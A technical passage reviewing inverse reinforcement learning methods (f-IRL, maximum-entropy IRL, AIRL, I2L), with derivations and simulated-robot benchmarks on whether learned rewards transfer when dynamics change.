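A designer who knows the target density could try log ρᴱ(s) as a fixed reward, an option that Gu and colleagues include in their toolkit. This reward is exactly right in the one-step example, since log 0.8 − log 0.2 = log 4, but it fails in longer tasks. Lee and colleagues point out that a policy that maximises it will simply go to the most likely state.

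The difference is clearest when the target is uniform, because log ρᴱ(s) is then the same for every state. Ni and colleagues trained f-IRL on a uniform target in a square room where the agent always starts in one corner. The learned reward increased with distance from that corner, since an agent needs an extra incentive to spend as much time far away as nearby. The reward therefore depends on how hard each state is to reach in that room as well as on the target. This matters for their claim that f-IRL can recover a reward that works under any dynamics.

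### Random outcomes

The derivation depends on the formula for ρ_θ(τ), which is exact only if the dynamics are deterministic. Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that using the formula with random dynamics amounts to assuming the agent has some control over random outcomes. Gleave and Toyer add that the starting state must be deterministic too.

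For example, suppose an agent can step to a safe state with reward 1 or attempt a jump, which is equally likely to land in a good state with reward 4 or a bad state with reward −4. The average reward is 1 for stepping and 0 for jumping, so with α = 1 a correct maximum-entropy policy jumps 27 per cent of the time. The formula instead weights the three possible runs by e¹, ½e⁴ and ½e⁻⁴. This gives a 91 per cent probability of jumping and implies that nearly every jump lands in the good state.

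SAC learns from real outcomes, so its policy doesn't have this optimism, but the covariance gradient still contains the mistake. If the reward of the good landing rises, the agent jumps more often, so its visits to the bad landing also increase, by 0.05 per unit of reward. The covariance gives −0.02 instead, because no single run can land in both places. An f-IRL update could therefore have the wrong sign in a random environment.

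Maximum-entropy IRL is easily corrected by holding the dynamics fixed and optimising only the policy, as Levine does. This gives the causal-entropy version that Gleave and Toyer describe, whose gradient is still the difference in visits and remains valid when outcomes are random. Correcting f-IRL would require working out how the policy responds to each change in reward, which the plain covariance doesn't do. The error is probably small in Ni and colleagues' robot experiments, because the simulated robots move deterministically from slightly varied starting positions. It could be much larger for a robot on slippery ground.

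### Mixing in the demonstrations

Ni and colleagues found that the learner gained little from the exact gradient when its behaviour was far from the demonstrator's. The two-state example suggests why. If the learner visits s₁ in 1 per cent of runs, the exact forward-KL gradient for the reward at s₁ is large, at −0.79. But a sample of ten runs has a 90 per cent chance of containing no visit to s₁, and the estimated gradient is then zero.

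When demonstrations are available, Ni and colleagues therefore calculate the covariance over a mixture of ten learner trajectories and ten demonstrator trajectories. The mixture nearly always includes visits to s₁, but using it changes the quantity that the algorithm estimates. In this example, the average gradient becomes −19, about 24 times the exact value. The direction is still right, and the size matters less because they use Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps. With more states, the bias can also change the direction.

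The bias does no harm at an exact match. All the ratios are then 1, so h_f is constant and its covariance with anything is zero, whichever trajectories the algorithm uses. But if an exact match is impossible, the mixed gradient and the exact gradient can lead to different rewards.

### Results with the demonstrator's own dynamics

The main benchmarks date from 2020. Ni and colleagues trained demonstrators with SAC on four simulated bodies and gave each method 1, 4 or 16 of their trajectories. They trained each learner three times and divided its average return by the demonstrator's. With one trajectory, the results were:

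| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, forward KL | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| f-IRL, reverse KL | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| f-IRL, Jensen–Shannon | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| f-MAX, reverse KL | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Behaviour cloning scored zero on all four bodies. The older maximum-entropy method was as good as f-IRL on every body except the ant, and with 16 trajectories it nearly matched f-IRL there too, scoring 0.81 against 0.84 for forward KL. Its low score with one trajectory is uncertain, because the return averaged 3,179 with a standard deviation of 2,721, which suggests that at least one of the three runs largely failed. The reverse-KL version of f-IRL varied almost as much. Three runs are too few to show that forward KL is the better choice.

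f-IRL had a clearer advantage over f-MAX, and it was also easier to tune. The same settings worked on all four bodies, apart from a larger reward network for the ant. f-MAX needed normalised states on three bodies and failed with them on HalfCheetah. AIRL did worst of the inverse methods, scoring 0.19 on HalfCheetah and almost nothing elsewhere. Ni and colleagues had reimplemented it with SAC and a state-only reward, and could not make it work on the other bodies despite extensive tuning, so this says little about the original algorithm.

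The test most relevant to a reusable reward is to discard the policy and train a new one from scratch on the learned reward. Ni and colleagues did this with rewards learned from one trajectory, averaging f-IRL over its three divergences:

| Reward from | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

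Both methods pass this test. On the ant, the maximum-entropy reward produced a much better policy the second time (0.79, up from 0.54). The weaker first result may therefore have come from training the policy and the reward together rather than from a poor reward.

Ni and colleagues also used the learned reward to help with a different task in the same square room. They put a goal with reward 1 in the corner opposite the start and distractions with reward 0.1 in the other two corners. SAC alone always ended up at a distraction. They added a bonus of λ(γ r(s') − r(s)) on each step, where r is the reward that f-IRL had learned for the uniform target. A bonus of this form doesn't change which policy is best, but it rewards moving away from the start. With the bonus, SAC reached the goal under a wide range of settings.

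Later work has improved on these results. In 2023, for example, Chang and colleagues found that OOPS did much better than f-IRL on HalfCheetah. They measured how well the trained policies performed, so the comparison doesn't show which method produces a better reward.

### When no policy can match the target

f-IRL does not require a reachable target. Ghasemipour and colleagues make the same point about f-MAX, and regard it as an advantage that a designer can sketch a distribution which no policy produces exactly. An adversarial method can still return its best policy in that case. A method that returns a reward also needs that reward to settle, and it may not.

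In the three-square corridor, the demonstrator jumps over B, so its shares of time on A, B and C are (0.1, 0, 0.9), while the learner's fastest policy gives (0.1, 0.09, 0.81). Maximum-entropy IRL changes each state's reward in proportion to the difference in shares. Since the learner can spend at most 0.81 of its time on C, the reward of C rises by at least 0.09 at every update. The reward of B keeps falling because the learner always visits B and the demonstrator never does. The learner's policy approaches the fastest one, which is sensible, but the rewards grow without limit.

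Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied this use of maximum-entropy IRL in setting B. They recognise that there may be no policy that matches the demonstrated distribution, and propose testing for this by comparing the ranks of two matrices. The test only checks whether the flow equations have a solution, and it allows negative probabilities. The corridor passes because the equations hold if the learner on C stays there with probability 10/9 and steps back to B with probability −1/9. The linear program for reachability rules out such solutions. To handle mismatched dynamics, Viano and colleagues train the policy against an opponent that perturbs the learner's dynamics.

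To see whether f-IRL with forward KL has the same problem, take a corridor run of only two steps. The demonstrator jumps to C and stays, so it visits C twice. Starting from A, the learner has five possible runs: A–A, A–B, B–A, B–B and B–C. If P is the probability of B–C, the forward KL is log(2/P), which can never fall below log 2. With α = 1 and a step size of 1, each update raises the reward of C by:

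| P | Maximum-entropy IRL | f-IRL, exact gradient | f-IRL, mixed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 4.45 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Limit as P approaches 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |

The exact gradient is never zero at a finite reward, because P stays below 1, but it shrinks as P approaches 1. Raising P from 0.9 to 0.99 takes about as much extra reward as raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, but the second rise needs about ten times as many updates. The reward therefore grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of updates.

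Close to the limit, the mixed gradient still adds 0.25 to the reward of C and subtracts 0.25 from the reward of B at every update, so the practical version of f-IRL has the same fault as maximum-entropy IRL. Adam could also keep the rewards changing in the exact version, because it enlarges steps when gradients are small.

Two features of the implementation would stop this growth. Ni and colleagues limit the output of the reward network to values between −10 and 10, and in the benchmarks they also apply weight decay, which pulls the network's parameters towards zero. In the corridor, the rewards of C and B would drift towards 10 and −10, and their final sizes would depend more on these limits than on the demonstrator.

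One of Ni and colleagues' own experiments has targets that are partly out of reach. They specified densities for the fingertip of a two-jointed arm, using either one normal distribution or a mixture of two, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The centres lie 0.21 from the arm's base, which is the arm's maximum reach, so more than half of each target is beyond it. f-IRL still came closer to the targets than the other methods did. Its forward-KL version did best on forward KL, and its Jensen–Shannon version did best on reverse KL. Because they specified the densities directly, they used the exact gradient. The experiment shows that the policy can be good when the target is unreachable, but it doesn't test whether the reward settles.

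The rewards can differ even more when the learner can't visit one of the demonstrated states. In the corridor with the barrier, the demonstrator spends 0.81 of its time on C, which the learner can't enter. Maximum-entropy IRL produces a learner that divides its time almost equally between A and B, while the reward of C rises by 0.81 at every update without affecting the policy. Exact f-IRL settles on a similar policy. With a separate reward for each square, it never changes the reward of C, because none of the learner's runs go there. If the barrier were then removed, an agent trained on the maximum-entropy reward would go straight to C, whereas an agent trained on the exact f-IRL reward could judge C only by its initial reward.

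## Training on the learned reward in new dynamics

In setting A, a new policy trains on the learned reward after the dynamics change. This can fail even if the reward worked perfectly in the old environment, because many rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment produce different behaviour in another.

### Reward shaping

One source of this ambiguity is reward shaping, which adds a term to the reward for each step:

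r̂(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function of the state. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which no policy can change, so the same policies remain best. This holds under any dynamics, as long as the reward uses the next state the agent actually reaches.

The trouble starts when a learned reward depends only on the state and the action. The old environment's next state is then built into it. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent then returns to S. With γ = 1 and potentials of 0 at S, 1 at A and −1 at B, the rewards are:

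| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action a in S | 0 | 1 |
| Action b in S | 0 | −1 |
| Return from A | 1 | 0 |
| Return from B | −1 | 0 |

Under both rewards, the best policy always takes action a and gains 1 per round trip. Suppose the two actions swap their effects. An agent trained on the shaped reward still takes action a, which now leads to B. It still gains 1 per round trip under the shaped reward but loses 1 under the true reward.

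Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate how ambiguous the reward is when the demonstrator maximises reward plus entropy. With n states and k actions, a state–action reward has nk entries, but even a perfectly known policy fixes only n(k − 1) of them, leaving one number per state free. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that a state–action reward must be known up to a constant to generalise to new environments, and that knowing it up to shaping is not enough.

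Rewards that also depend on the next state are even more ambiguous. When an action can randomly lead to several states, a designer could move reward from one outcome to another without changing the action's average reward. According to a theorem in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a method that cannot detect such changes cannot guarantee the right optimal policies under any other dynamics.

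### The transfer theorem

AIRL and f-IRL reduce the ambiguity by making the learned reward depend only on the current state. Ni and colleagues take their guarantee for f-IRL directly from a theorem by Fu and colleagues, which has three premises:

- The true reward r depends only on the state.
- All states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and links can form chains. Fu and colleagues call this "decomposability".
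- The learned reward r' also depends only on the state, and its optimal Q-values satisfy Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − f(s) for some function f.

Q(s,a) is the best return, including entropy, that an agent can get after taking action a in state s. The third premise therefore means that, in every state, the difference in Q between any two actions is the same under both rewards. Together, the premises imply that r' equals r plus a constant, so both rewards have the same optimal policies under all dynamics.

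The proof starts from the Bellman equation, Q(s,a) = r(s) + γ𝔼[V(s')], where V(s') is the best return from the next state. Subtracting f(s) from every Q-value in a state also lowers V(s) by f(s). Substituting this into the equation for r' gives

r'(s) = r(s) + γ𝔼[f(s')|s,a] − f(s)

Neither reward depends on the action, so the average of f over the next states must be the same for every action. If the dynamics are deterministic, f must have the same value at every state the agent can move to from s. Because the links connect all states, f is a constant c, and r' = r − (1 − γ)c.

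Adding a constant to the reward doesn't matter if all runs have the same length, but if runs can end early, a constant that makes the reward negative everywhere favours short ones.

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 in a single state. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it under new dynamics was optimal. With a state–action reward, the new policy was only slightly better than random.

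### When the links are missing or too weak

In the environment with states S, A and B, the true reward depends only on the state and is 0, 1 and −1 respectively. A and B are linked because S can lead to both, but no state can lead to both S and A. Because the states are not all linked, a learned reward can still be wrong even if it is state-only. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1.8, −1 and −3 also make A the better choice from S, by the same margin as the true reward. If a new environment lets the agent wait in a state, an agent trained on the true reward will wait in A, but one trained on the learned reward will wait in S, where the true reward is 0. Cao and colleagues use the same construction for environments that cycle through groups of states in a fixed order.

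Random outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose there are three linked states, X, Y and Z, with the same two actions available in each. One action leads to X or Z with equal probability, and the other leads to Y. The true reward is 1 at X and 0 elsewhere, but a reward of 1 at Z and 0 elsewhere explains the demonstrator's choices equally well. If the second reward is learned and a new environment lets the agent choose any state directly, the agent will go to Z instead of X.

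The theorem's proof fails here because equal averages of f don't imply equal values. Random dynamics require a stronger premise about links: if, in each state, a function's average over next states is the same for every action, the function must be constant. Cao and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying rewards that don't depend on actions. A random environment with 16 states and four actions will nearly always meet the stronger premise, since it provides 48 comparisons between actions to fix the 15 unknown differences between the function's values.

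Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also recognise that linked states are not enough. They propose a different condition, rank(P − I) = n − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the optimal policy and I is the identity matrix. But the environment with X, Y and Z meets this condition too, and its reward still fails to transfer. Their proof averages over the demonstrator's actions before solving for f, which discards the comparison between actions that Fu and colleagues' proof relies on.

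*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) uses random matrix theory to argue that large environments nearly always meet the rank condition. It concludes that poor transfer comes from the variance of the reinforcement-learning algorithm, not from AIRL itself. The conclusion doesn't follow, because meeting the rank condition doesn't guarantee transfer.

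Their main model also draws each row of P at random from all possible distributions, so an agent can jump from any state to any other. All but one of the singular values of P − I are then close to 1, far from the zero that would break the condition. Physical movement is much more local. For an agent that wanders at random along a corridor of 100 squares, the smallest non-zero singular value is about 0.0005, so the condition only barely holds.

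### Does matching states give the right Q-values?

Ni and colleagues assume the premise about Q-values rather than deriving it from the match in state distributions that f-IRL is designed to achieve. That match is not sufficient by itself, because two agents that circle a ring in opposite directions can have the same state distribution while preferring different actions everywhere.

The premise does follow from an exact match if the demonstrator also maximises a state-only reward plus entropy. The demonstrator and learner then earn the same return under every state-only reward. Each maximises return plus entropy under its own reward, so no policy with the same state distribution can have higher entropy than either. If their policies differed, a policy halfway between them would have the same state distribution and higher entropy than both, which is impossible. The policies are therefore identical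 in every state they visit, so the Q-values differ only by a function of the state.

This argument applies to a demonstrator trained with SAC on a state-only reward, but not to a person who works from habit or to a target density that a designer has written down. A uniform target in a square room, for instance, isn't the behaviour of an agent with some true reward. The reward that f-IRL learned for this target depends on the room's layout, so training on it after adding a wall would generally produce a different distribution.

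### Limited data

Demonstrations cover only some states, and a change in dynamics may push the new agent into others. A crippled robot crawls in postures that a healthy one never adopts, and its reward in those postures depends on how the reward network generalises. Reward training may provide some information about such states, since f-IRL's learner visits many of them before it moves well. However, Fu and colleagues warn that a reward can "forget" earlier policies and fit only the current one. They reduce the problem by training AIRL's discriminator on samples from the last 20 iterations.

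Small errors can also matter in states that the data do cover. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, and a true reward of 1 in state 1. Actions have no effect in one demonstrator's environment, while in the other's, one action in state 0 makes staying there slightly more likely. A learned reward with the wrong sign, −1 in state 1, explains both demonstrators' behavior almost perfectly.

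If that action raises the chance of staying by one percentage point and γ = 0.9, the second demonstrator chooses it 49.8 per cent of the time, while an agent with the reversed reward would choose it 50.2 per cent. An observer would need about 200,000 recorded choices to tell the two apart reliably.

Suppose a new environment always moves the agent from state 0 to state 1, where it can choose to stay or leave. The true reward favours staying, while the reversed reward favours leaving. Excluding entropy, the true return is 9.5 for the policy trained on the true reward and 5.0 for the policy trained on the reversed one.

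In this example, both the true and the learned reward depend only on the state, so a state-only reward is not a sufficient safeguard. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a guarantee for demonstrations from a single environment, but only for small changes in its dynamics.

### The disabled-ant test

Fu and colleagues introduced the main test of reward transfer on a simulated robot. The demonstrator is a healthy ant that runs forwards with its body sideways to the direction of travel. For the second stage, they shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs, so it has to turn to face the direction of travel and crawl with its hind legs.

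Ni and colleagues repeated the test with f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL. They learned a reward from the healthy ant, used SAC to train a new policy for the disabled ant on that reward, and measured its return under the true reward:

| What was transferred | Return on the disabled ant | Share of the true reward's result |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL policy, unchanged | −29.9 as printed | – |
| AIRL reward | 130.3 | 41% |
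| Maximum-entropy IRL reward | 145.5 | 46% |
| f-IRL reward | 141.1 | 45% |
| True reward | 315.5 | 100% |

The GAIL figure appears to be a copying error. Fu and colleagues originally reported −29.9 as GAIL's score in a maze and −58.8 as its score on the disabled ant. Either way, the old policy fails to move the new body forwards.

A policy trained on the f-IRL reward reaches about 45 per cent of the return from training on the true reward. f-IRL does not beat maximum-entropy IRL, and its lead over AIRL is small. Ni and colleagues took the AIRL score from Fu and colleagues because their own version of AIRL scored lower. The true-reward score also comes from Fu and colleagues, who used an older algorithm called TRPO. SAC might have scored higher on the true reward, in which case the f-IRL percentage would be lower.

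In their appendix, Ni and colleagues report a higher f-IRL score of 232.5, or 74 per cent, from the best single training run with up to 50 demonstrations. This higher score suggests that results vary considerably between runs, or that more demonstrations help. It does not show that f-IRL is better, because Ni and colleagues compare it with the other methods' earlier scores.

Some of the shortfall may arise before the dynamics change. When Ni and colleagues retrained a policy on the f-IRL reward for a standard healthy ant, it reached 82 per cent of the demonstrator's return. That test used a single demonstration and a slightly different ant, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, most of the loss seems to come from the new body.

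### Actions in the true reward

The ant's true reward includes a penalty for high torques, so the test violates the theorem's first premise. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) identifies this as the main reason for AIRL's low score. It introduces EAIRL, which learns a state–action reward and uses "empowerment", a measure of how much an agent can influence its next state, as the shaping potential. In a similar test with two disabled front legs, the average returns over five runs were:

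| Reward | Return | Share of the true reward's result |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, states and actions | 46.1 | 11% |
| AIRL, states only | 175.5 | 41% |
| EAIRL, states and actions | 348.4 | 81% |
| True reward | 432.7 | 100% |

Agents trained on the state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over, as one would expect without a torque penalty. But AIRL's state–action reward also did poorly, so including actions is not enough. EAIRL also changes how the policy trains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

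A state-only reward can also turn a penalty on actions into a penalty on states. If a heavy robot avoids a hill because climbing takes too much effort, a reward fitted to its route may penalise being on the hill. A light robot trained on this reward would then avoid the hill too, even if it could climb easily. If the designer knows the effort penalty, it is safer to include it while learning the reward as well as afterwards, because the learned part is then less likely to duplicate it.

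The form of the reward may also matter. Fu and colleagues used a linear function of the state for AIRL's reward in their robot experiments, whereas f-IRL used a neural network. A linear function can reward forward speed but has little capacity to describe a particular gait. This limitation may help when the new body needs a different gait, although neither experiment tested the effect of the reward's form separately.

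### Later results and the choice of training algorithm

Later attempts to reproduce AIRL's transfer have had mixed results. With the method in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the disabled ant failed to relearn how to walk. The paper suggests that Fu and colleagues' particular changes to the leg sizes may have made walking easier to relearn.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues argue that such failures come from using the wrong algorithm at each stage. They recommend learning the reward with PPO, which trains only on data from the current policy, and then training the new policy with SAC, which reuses old data and explores more. They tested this combination on three changes of maze and two changes to the ant (disabled legs and legs twice the normal length), with five runs each. In all five tests, the combination performed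 nearly as well as SAC trained on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly.

These are the most encouraging results for the disabled ant. If the rewards depended only on the state, as in the accompanying theory, a missing torque penalty can't explain all of the earlier shortfall. The comparison didn't include f-IRL, so it doesn't show whether f-IRL would also benefit from PPO.

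Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the difference is less convincing than the results. They derive that a reward learned with SAC contains the extra term

γα𝔼[log π(a'|s')]

where π is the policy in the old environment. This would tie the reward to the old dynamics. But the derivation assumes that the demonstrator ignores entropy while the learner maximises it. If both maximise entropy with the same weight α, the term cancels. Ni and colleagues trained both the demonstrator and the learner with SAC, using the same settings, so this term is unlikely to explain f-IRL's result.

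### Demonstrations from several environments

Another way to learn a reward that transfers is to record the demonstrator under more than one set of dynamics. In the environment with X, Y and Z, one demonstration in which the agent could choose between X and Z would show which it preferred. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to identify even a state–action reward up to a constant, if the environments' dynamics differ in suitable ways and the demonstrators' policies are known exactly.

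With finite data, the environments must also differ enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this difference by the angles between the sets of shaping terms that each environment leaves undetermined. If the angles are large, few errors in the reward can go undetected in both environments, and the loss from transferring the reward to any dynamics is bounded.

Villin and colleagues use this to choose the environments in which to record the demonstrator. Their algorithm first records the demonstrator in each available environment. It then estimates how strongly each environment's optimal policy depends on the parts of the reward that remain uncertain, and makes the next recording where this dependence is greatest.

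After n rounds, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly as 1/n. The guarantee extends to other dynamics, but with an error that more demonstrations may not remove. In experiments, the procedure needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods.

The theory assumes a reward that is linear in known features, which is much simpler than f-IRL's network. It also requires a demonstrator who can perform the task in several environments. Villin and colleagues point out that this requirement is reasonable in a laboratory, where changing an object's mass or friction costs less than a skilled operator's time. The requirement is less practical for an ant with disabled legs, because recording an expert with that body would require solving the transfer problem first.

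### Rewards learned in the learner's own dynamics

A designer can use f-IRL's update in setting B, but there is less reason to expect the resulting reward to transfer to another change in dynamics, because it also has to compensate for the learner's limitations.

The one-step choice between s₁ and s₂ shows this even when the target is reachable. The demonstrator has reliable actions and picks s₁ 80 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward 1.39 higher for s₁. Suppose the learner's actions lead to the wrong state one time in ten. To reach s₁ 80 per cent of the time, it must aim for s₁ in 87.5 per cent of its runs, which requires a reward difference of 2.43. A third agent with reliable actions, trained on this reward, would choose s₁ 92 per cent of the time.

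With the true reward, the unreliable learner would reach s₁ only 70 per cent of the time. In setting B, therefore, a method that exactly matches the demonstrator's states will not recover the demonstrator's reward, and vice versa.

If the learner's actions fail three times in ten, it can reach s₁ at most 70 per cent of the time, and no finite reward makes its state visits match the demonstrator's. Maximum-entropy IRL then keeps increasing the reward difference up to the limits on the network's output. A reliable agent trained on the final reward would choose s₁ almost every time.

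Another problem is that the rewards of states the learner cannot enter have no effect on its behaviour. According to Villin and colleagues, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal changes to these rewards. A designer who needs a reward for a third environment should therefore learn it in the demonstrator's dynamics if possible, and otherwise test it in the third environment before relying on it.

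## Indirect imitation through a buffer of the learner's own trajectories

When the learner's dynamics differ from the demonstrator's, the learner may be unable to produce the demonstrator's state distribution, and the demonstrator's actions would have different effects in the learner's environment. Gangwani and Peng's indirect imitation learning (I2L) instead trains the learner to imitate the states and actions in its own past trajectories, which are easier to reproduce. I2L stores the trajectories that most resemble the demonstrator's in a buffer and replaces them as the learner produces better ones. It learns a policy for the learner's environment but doesn't produce a reusable reward.

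### The bound behind the method

I2L starts from the maximum-likelihood form of IRL, with a function f(s,a) in place of the reward. Leaving aside constants and the scaling of ρ, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

𝔼ᴱ[f(s,a)] − log Z(f)

where Z(f) makes the probabilities of all trajectories sum to 1. AIRL can maximise this expression, but the first term requires the demonstrator's actions, which state-only recordings lack.

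I2L therefore introduces a surrogate, an agent in the learner's environment whose actions are available. Let ρᴮ(s,a) be its state–action distribution and 𝔼ᴮ the average over it (B for "buffer"). Suppose that f changes by at most L for each unit of distance between state–action pairs. Then for any pair x from the demonstrator and any pair y from the surrogate,

f(y) − f(x) ≤ L ‖y − x‖

A transport plan matches the surrogate's pairs with the demonstrator's. Averaging both sides over the plan gives 𝔼ᴮ[f] − 𝔼ᴱ[f] on the left and L times the plan's average distance on the right. This holds for every plan, including the cheapest one, whose average distance is the Wasserstein distance W. Rearranging gives the bound:

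𝔼ᴱ[f(s,a)] ≥ 𝔼ᴮ[f(s,a)] − L · W(ρᴱ, ρᴮ)

For example, suppose f is 0, 1 and 2 on squares A, B and C of the three-square corridor, regardless of the action, so L = 1. The demonstrator, which jumps from A to C, has an average score of 1.8. A surrogate that walks to C as fast as possible averages 1.71, and its state distribution is 0.09 from the demonstrator's. By the bound, the demonstrator's average is at least 1.71 − 0.09 = 1.62.

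Putting the bound into the likelihood gives a new objective:

max over f and ρᴮ:  𝔼ᴮ[f(s,a)] − log Z(f) − L · W(ρᴱ, ρᴮ)

This is a lower bound on the original objective, as maximisation requires, although Burnwal and colleagues call it an upper bound.

I2L alternates between two subproblems. The first is to find the best f while the surrogate is held fixed. This is ordinary IRL with the surrogate as the demonstrator, and AIRL can solve it because the surrogate's actions are known. The second is to bring the surrogate closer to the demonstrator while f is held fixed. In their conference slides, Gangwani and Peng describe the first as self-imitation within the learner's environment and the second as state-distribution matching across environments.

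The derivation omits the dynamics terms as constants. One of these is the log-probability of the demonstrator's transitions under the learner's dynamics, which is minus infinity if even one of those transitions is infeasible. The inequality for f still holds in that case, but the objective no longer has a clear meaning as a likelihood of the demonstrations.

### The training loop

The surrogate has no network of its own. It consists of a buffer of five stored trajectories. Each round of training has six steps:

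1. Run the current policy in the learner's environment and collect a few trajectories.
2. Train the Wasserstein critic g(s) to give high values to the demonstrator's states and low values to those in the buffer.
3. Score each new trajectory by the average of g over its states.
4. Add a new trajectory to the buffer if it scores higher than the worst one there, which it replaces.
5. Train AIRL's discriminator to distinguish the buffer's state–action pairs from those of the current policy.
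6. Update the policy with PPO, using the discriminator's log-ratio as the reward.

AIRL's discriminator has the form D = eᶠ / (eᶠ + π(a|s)), so the reward in step 6 is f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The critic affects the policy only by determining which trajectories stay in the buffer.

The critic changes from round to round, so I2L rescores the stored trajectories before it compares them with new ones. Here is one update with invented scores:

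| Trajectory | Score last round | Score now | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | New 1 replaces it |
| Stored 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | New 3 replaces it |
| Stored 3 | 0.41 | 0.45 | Stays |
| Stored 4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | Stays |
| Stored 5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | Stays |
| New 1 | – | 0.48 | Enters |
| New 2 | – | 0.25 | Discarded |
| New 3 | – | 0.55 | Enters |

The average score of the buffer under the current critic rises from 0.456 to 0.518. Stored 1 had the second-highest score in the previous round, but the new critic ranks it last. A trajectory's rank can fall like this when the buffer already contains too many of the states it visits.

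For a fixed critic, these replacements can never lower the buffer's average score. They can still increase the Wasserstein distance, because a different critic may be optimal for the new buffer. Suppose the demonstrator spends half its time in each of two places, one unit apart, and each stored trajectory stays in one place. With three trajectories in the first place and two in the second, the distance is 0.1, and the critic scores the second place higher. If three new trajectories in the second place arrive together, they replace all three in the first. The average score rises, but the distance grows to 0.5. The next critic will score the first place higher, but the learner may have stopped going there by then. This is less of a danger when the demonstration is a single steady gait, because one good trajectory can resemble all of it.

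### Why the buffer is easier to imitate

Every trajectory in the buffer comes from the learner's own environment, so the learner has made every stored transition. On the grid where the demonstrator moves diagonally and the learner can't, the buffer would contain zigzag paths, so a discriminator that compares the learner with these paths can't separate the two by looking for diagonal steps. The stored actions also suit the learner's body, which the demonstrator's actions may not.

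If the environment is deterministic, the learner can in principle reproduce the stored behaviour. If outcomes are random, the buffer may contain only lucky runs. An example is the learner in the three-square corridor whose jump from A to C falls short one time in five. Its highest-scoring runs are those in which the jump succeeds, so the buffer will soon contain only those. The buffer's shares of time on A, B and C are then (0.1, 0, 0.9), while the learner cannot do better than (0.1, 0.018, 0.882). No policy can produce the buffer's distribution, even though each step in the buffer is feasible.

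The buffer also doesn't remove the need for a compromise when the learner can't reach some demonstrated states. In the corridor with a barrier in front of C, the buffer fills with trajectories that go to B and wait, so I2L has the strengths and weaknesses of the Wasserstein distance.

Xue and colleagues include I2L among the methods that rely on experts visiting similar states under different dynamics. They warn that demonstrations can mislead a learner that cannot reach some of the demonstrated states, and propose leaving those states out of the comparison. I2L filters the learner's trajectories but compares them with every demonstrated state. It also still limits how far a more capable learner can surpass the demonstrator, because its critic gives higher scores to trajectories that resemble the demonstrator's.

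### Results under changed dynamics

Gangwani and Peng tested I2L on four simulated bodies, using one demonstration of 1,000 states for each. The demonstrator acted under the simulator's default settings. For the learner, they halved gravity, doubled the density of the body or tripled the friction in its joints, changing one property at a time. They averaged each score over eight training runs.

The main baseline was GAIL with a discriminator on single states. It was much more sensitive to the changes than I2L in the two cases that they single out:

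| Test | State-only GAIL | I2L |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, no mismatch | 5,974 | 5,240 |
| Half-Cheetah, double density | 923 | 3,975 |
| Hopper, no mismatch | 2,130 | 2,751 |
| Hopper, triple friction | 810 | 2,084 |

I2L kept about 76 per cent of its original return on both Half-Cheetah and Hopper, while state-only GAIL kept 15 per cent on Half-Cheetah and 38 per cent on Hopper. Half-Cheetah without a mismatch is also one of the tests in which another method outperformed I2L.

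The full comparison with GAIfO, which matches state transitions, gives a broader picture:

| Learner's environment | Method | Half-Cheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mismatch | GAIfO | 5,082 | 3,122 | 2,121 | 3,452 |
| | I2L | 5,240 | 4,107 | 2,751 | 3,320 |
| Half gravity | GAIfO | 1,518 | 2,995 | 1,683 | 594 |
| | I2L | 4,155 | 3,547 | 2,566 | 1,617 |
| Double density | GAIfO | −234 | 378 | 440 | 3,667 |
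| | I2L | 3,975 | 1,988 | 1,999 | 3,319 |
| Triple friction | GAIfO | 2,883 | 3,858 | 876 | 380 |
| | I2L | 5,554 | 3,825 | 2,084 | 1,145 |

In these results from Gangwani and Peng, I2L scores higher than GAIfO in ten of the 12 tests with a dynamics mismatch. GAIfO scores higher on the dense ant and, by less than 1 per cent, on Walker2d with high friction. It also scores higher on the ant without a mismatch.

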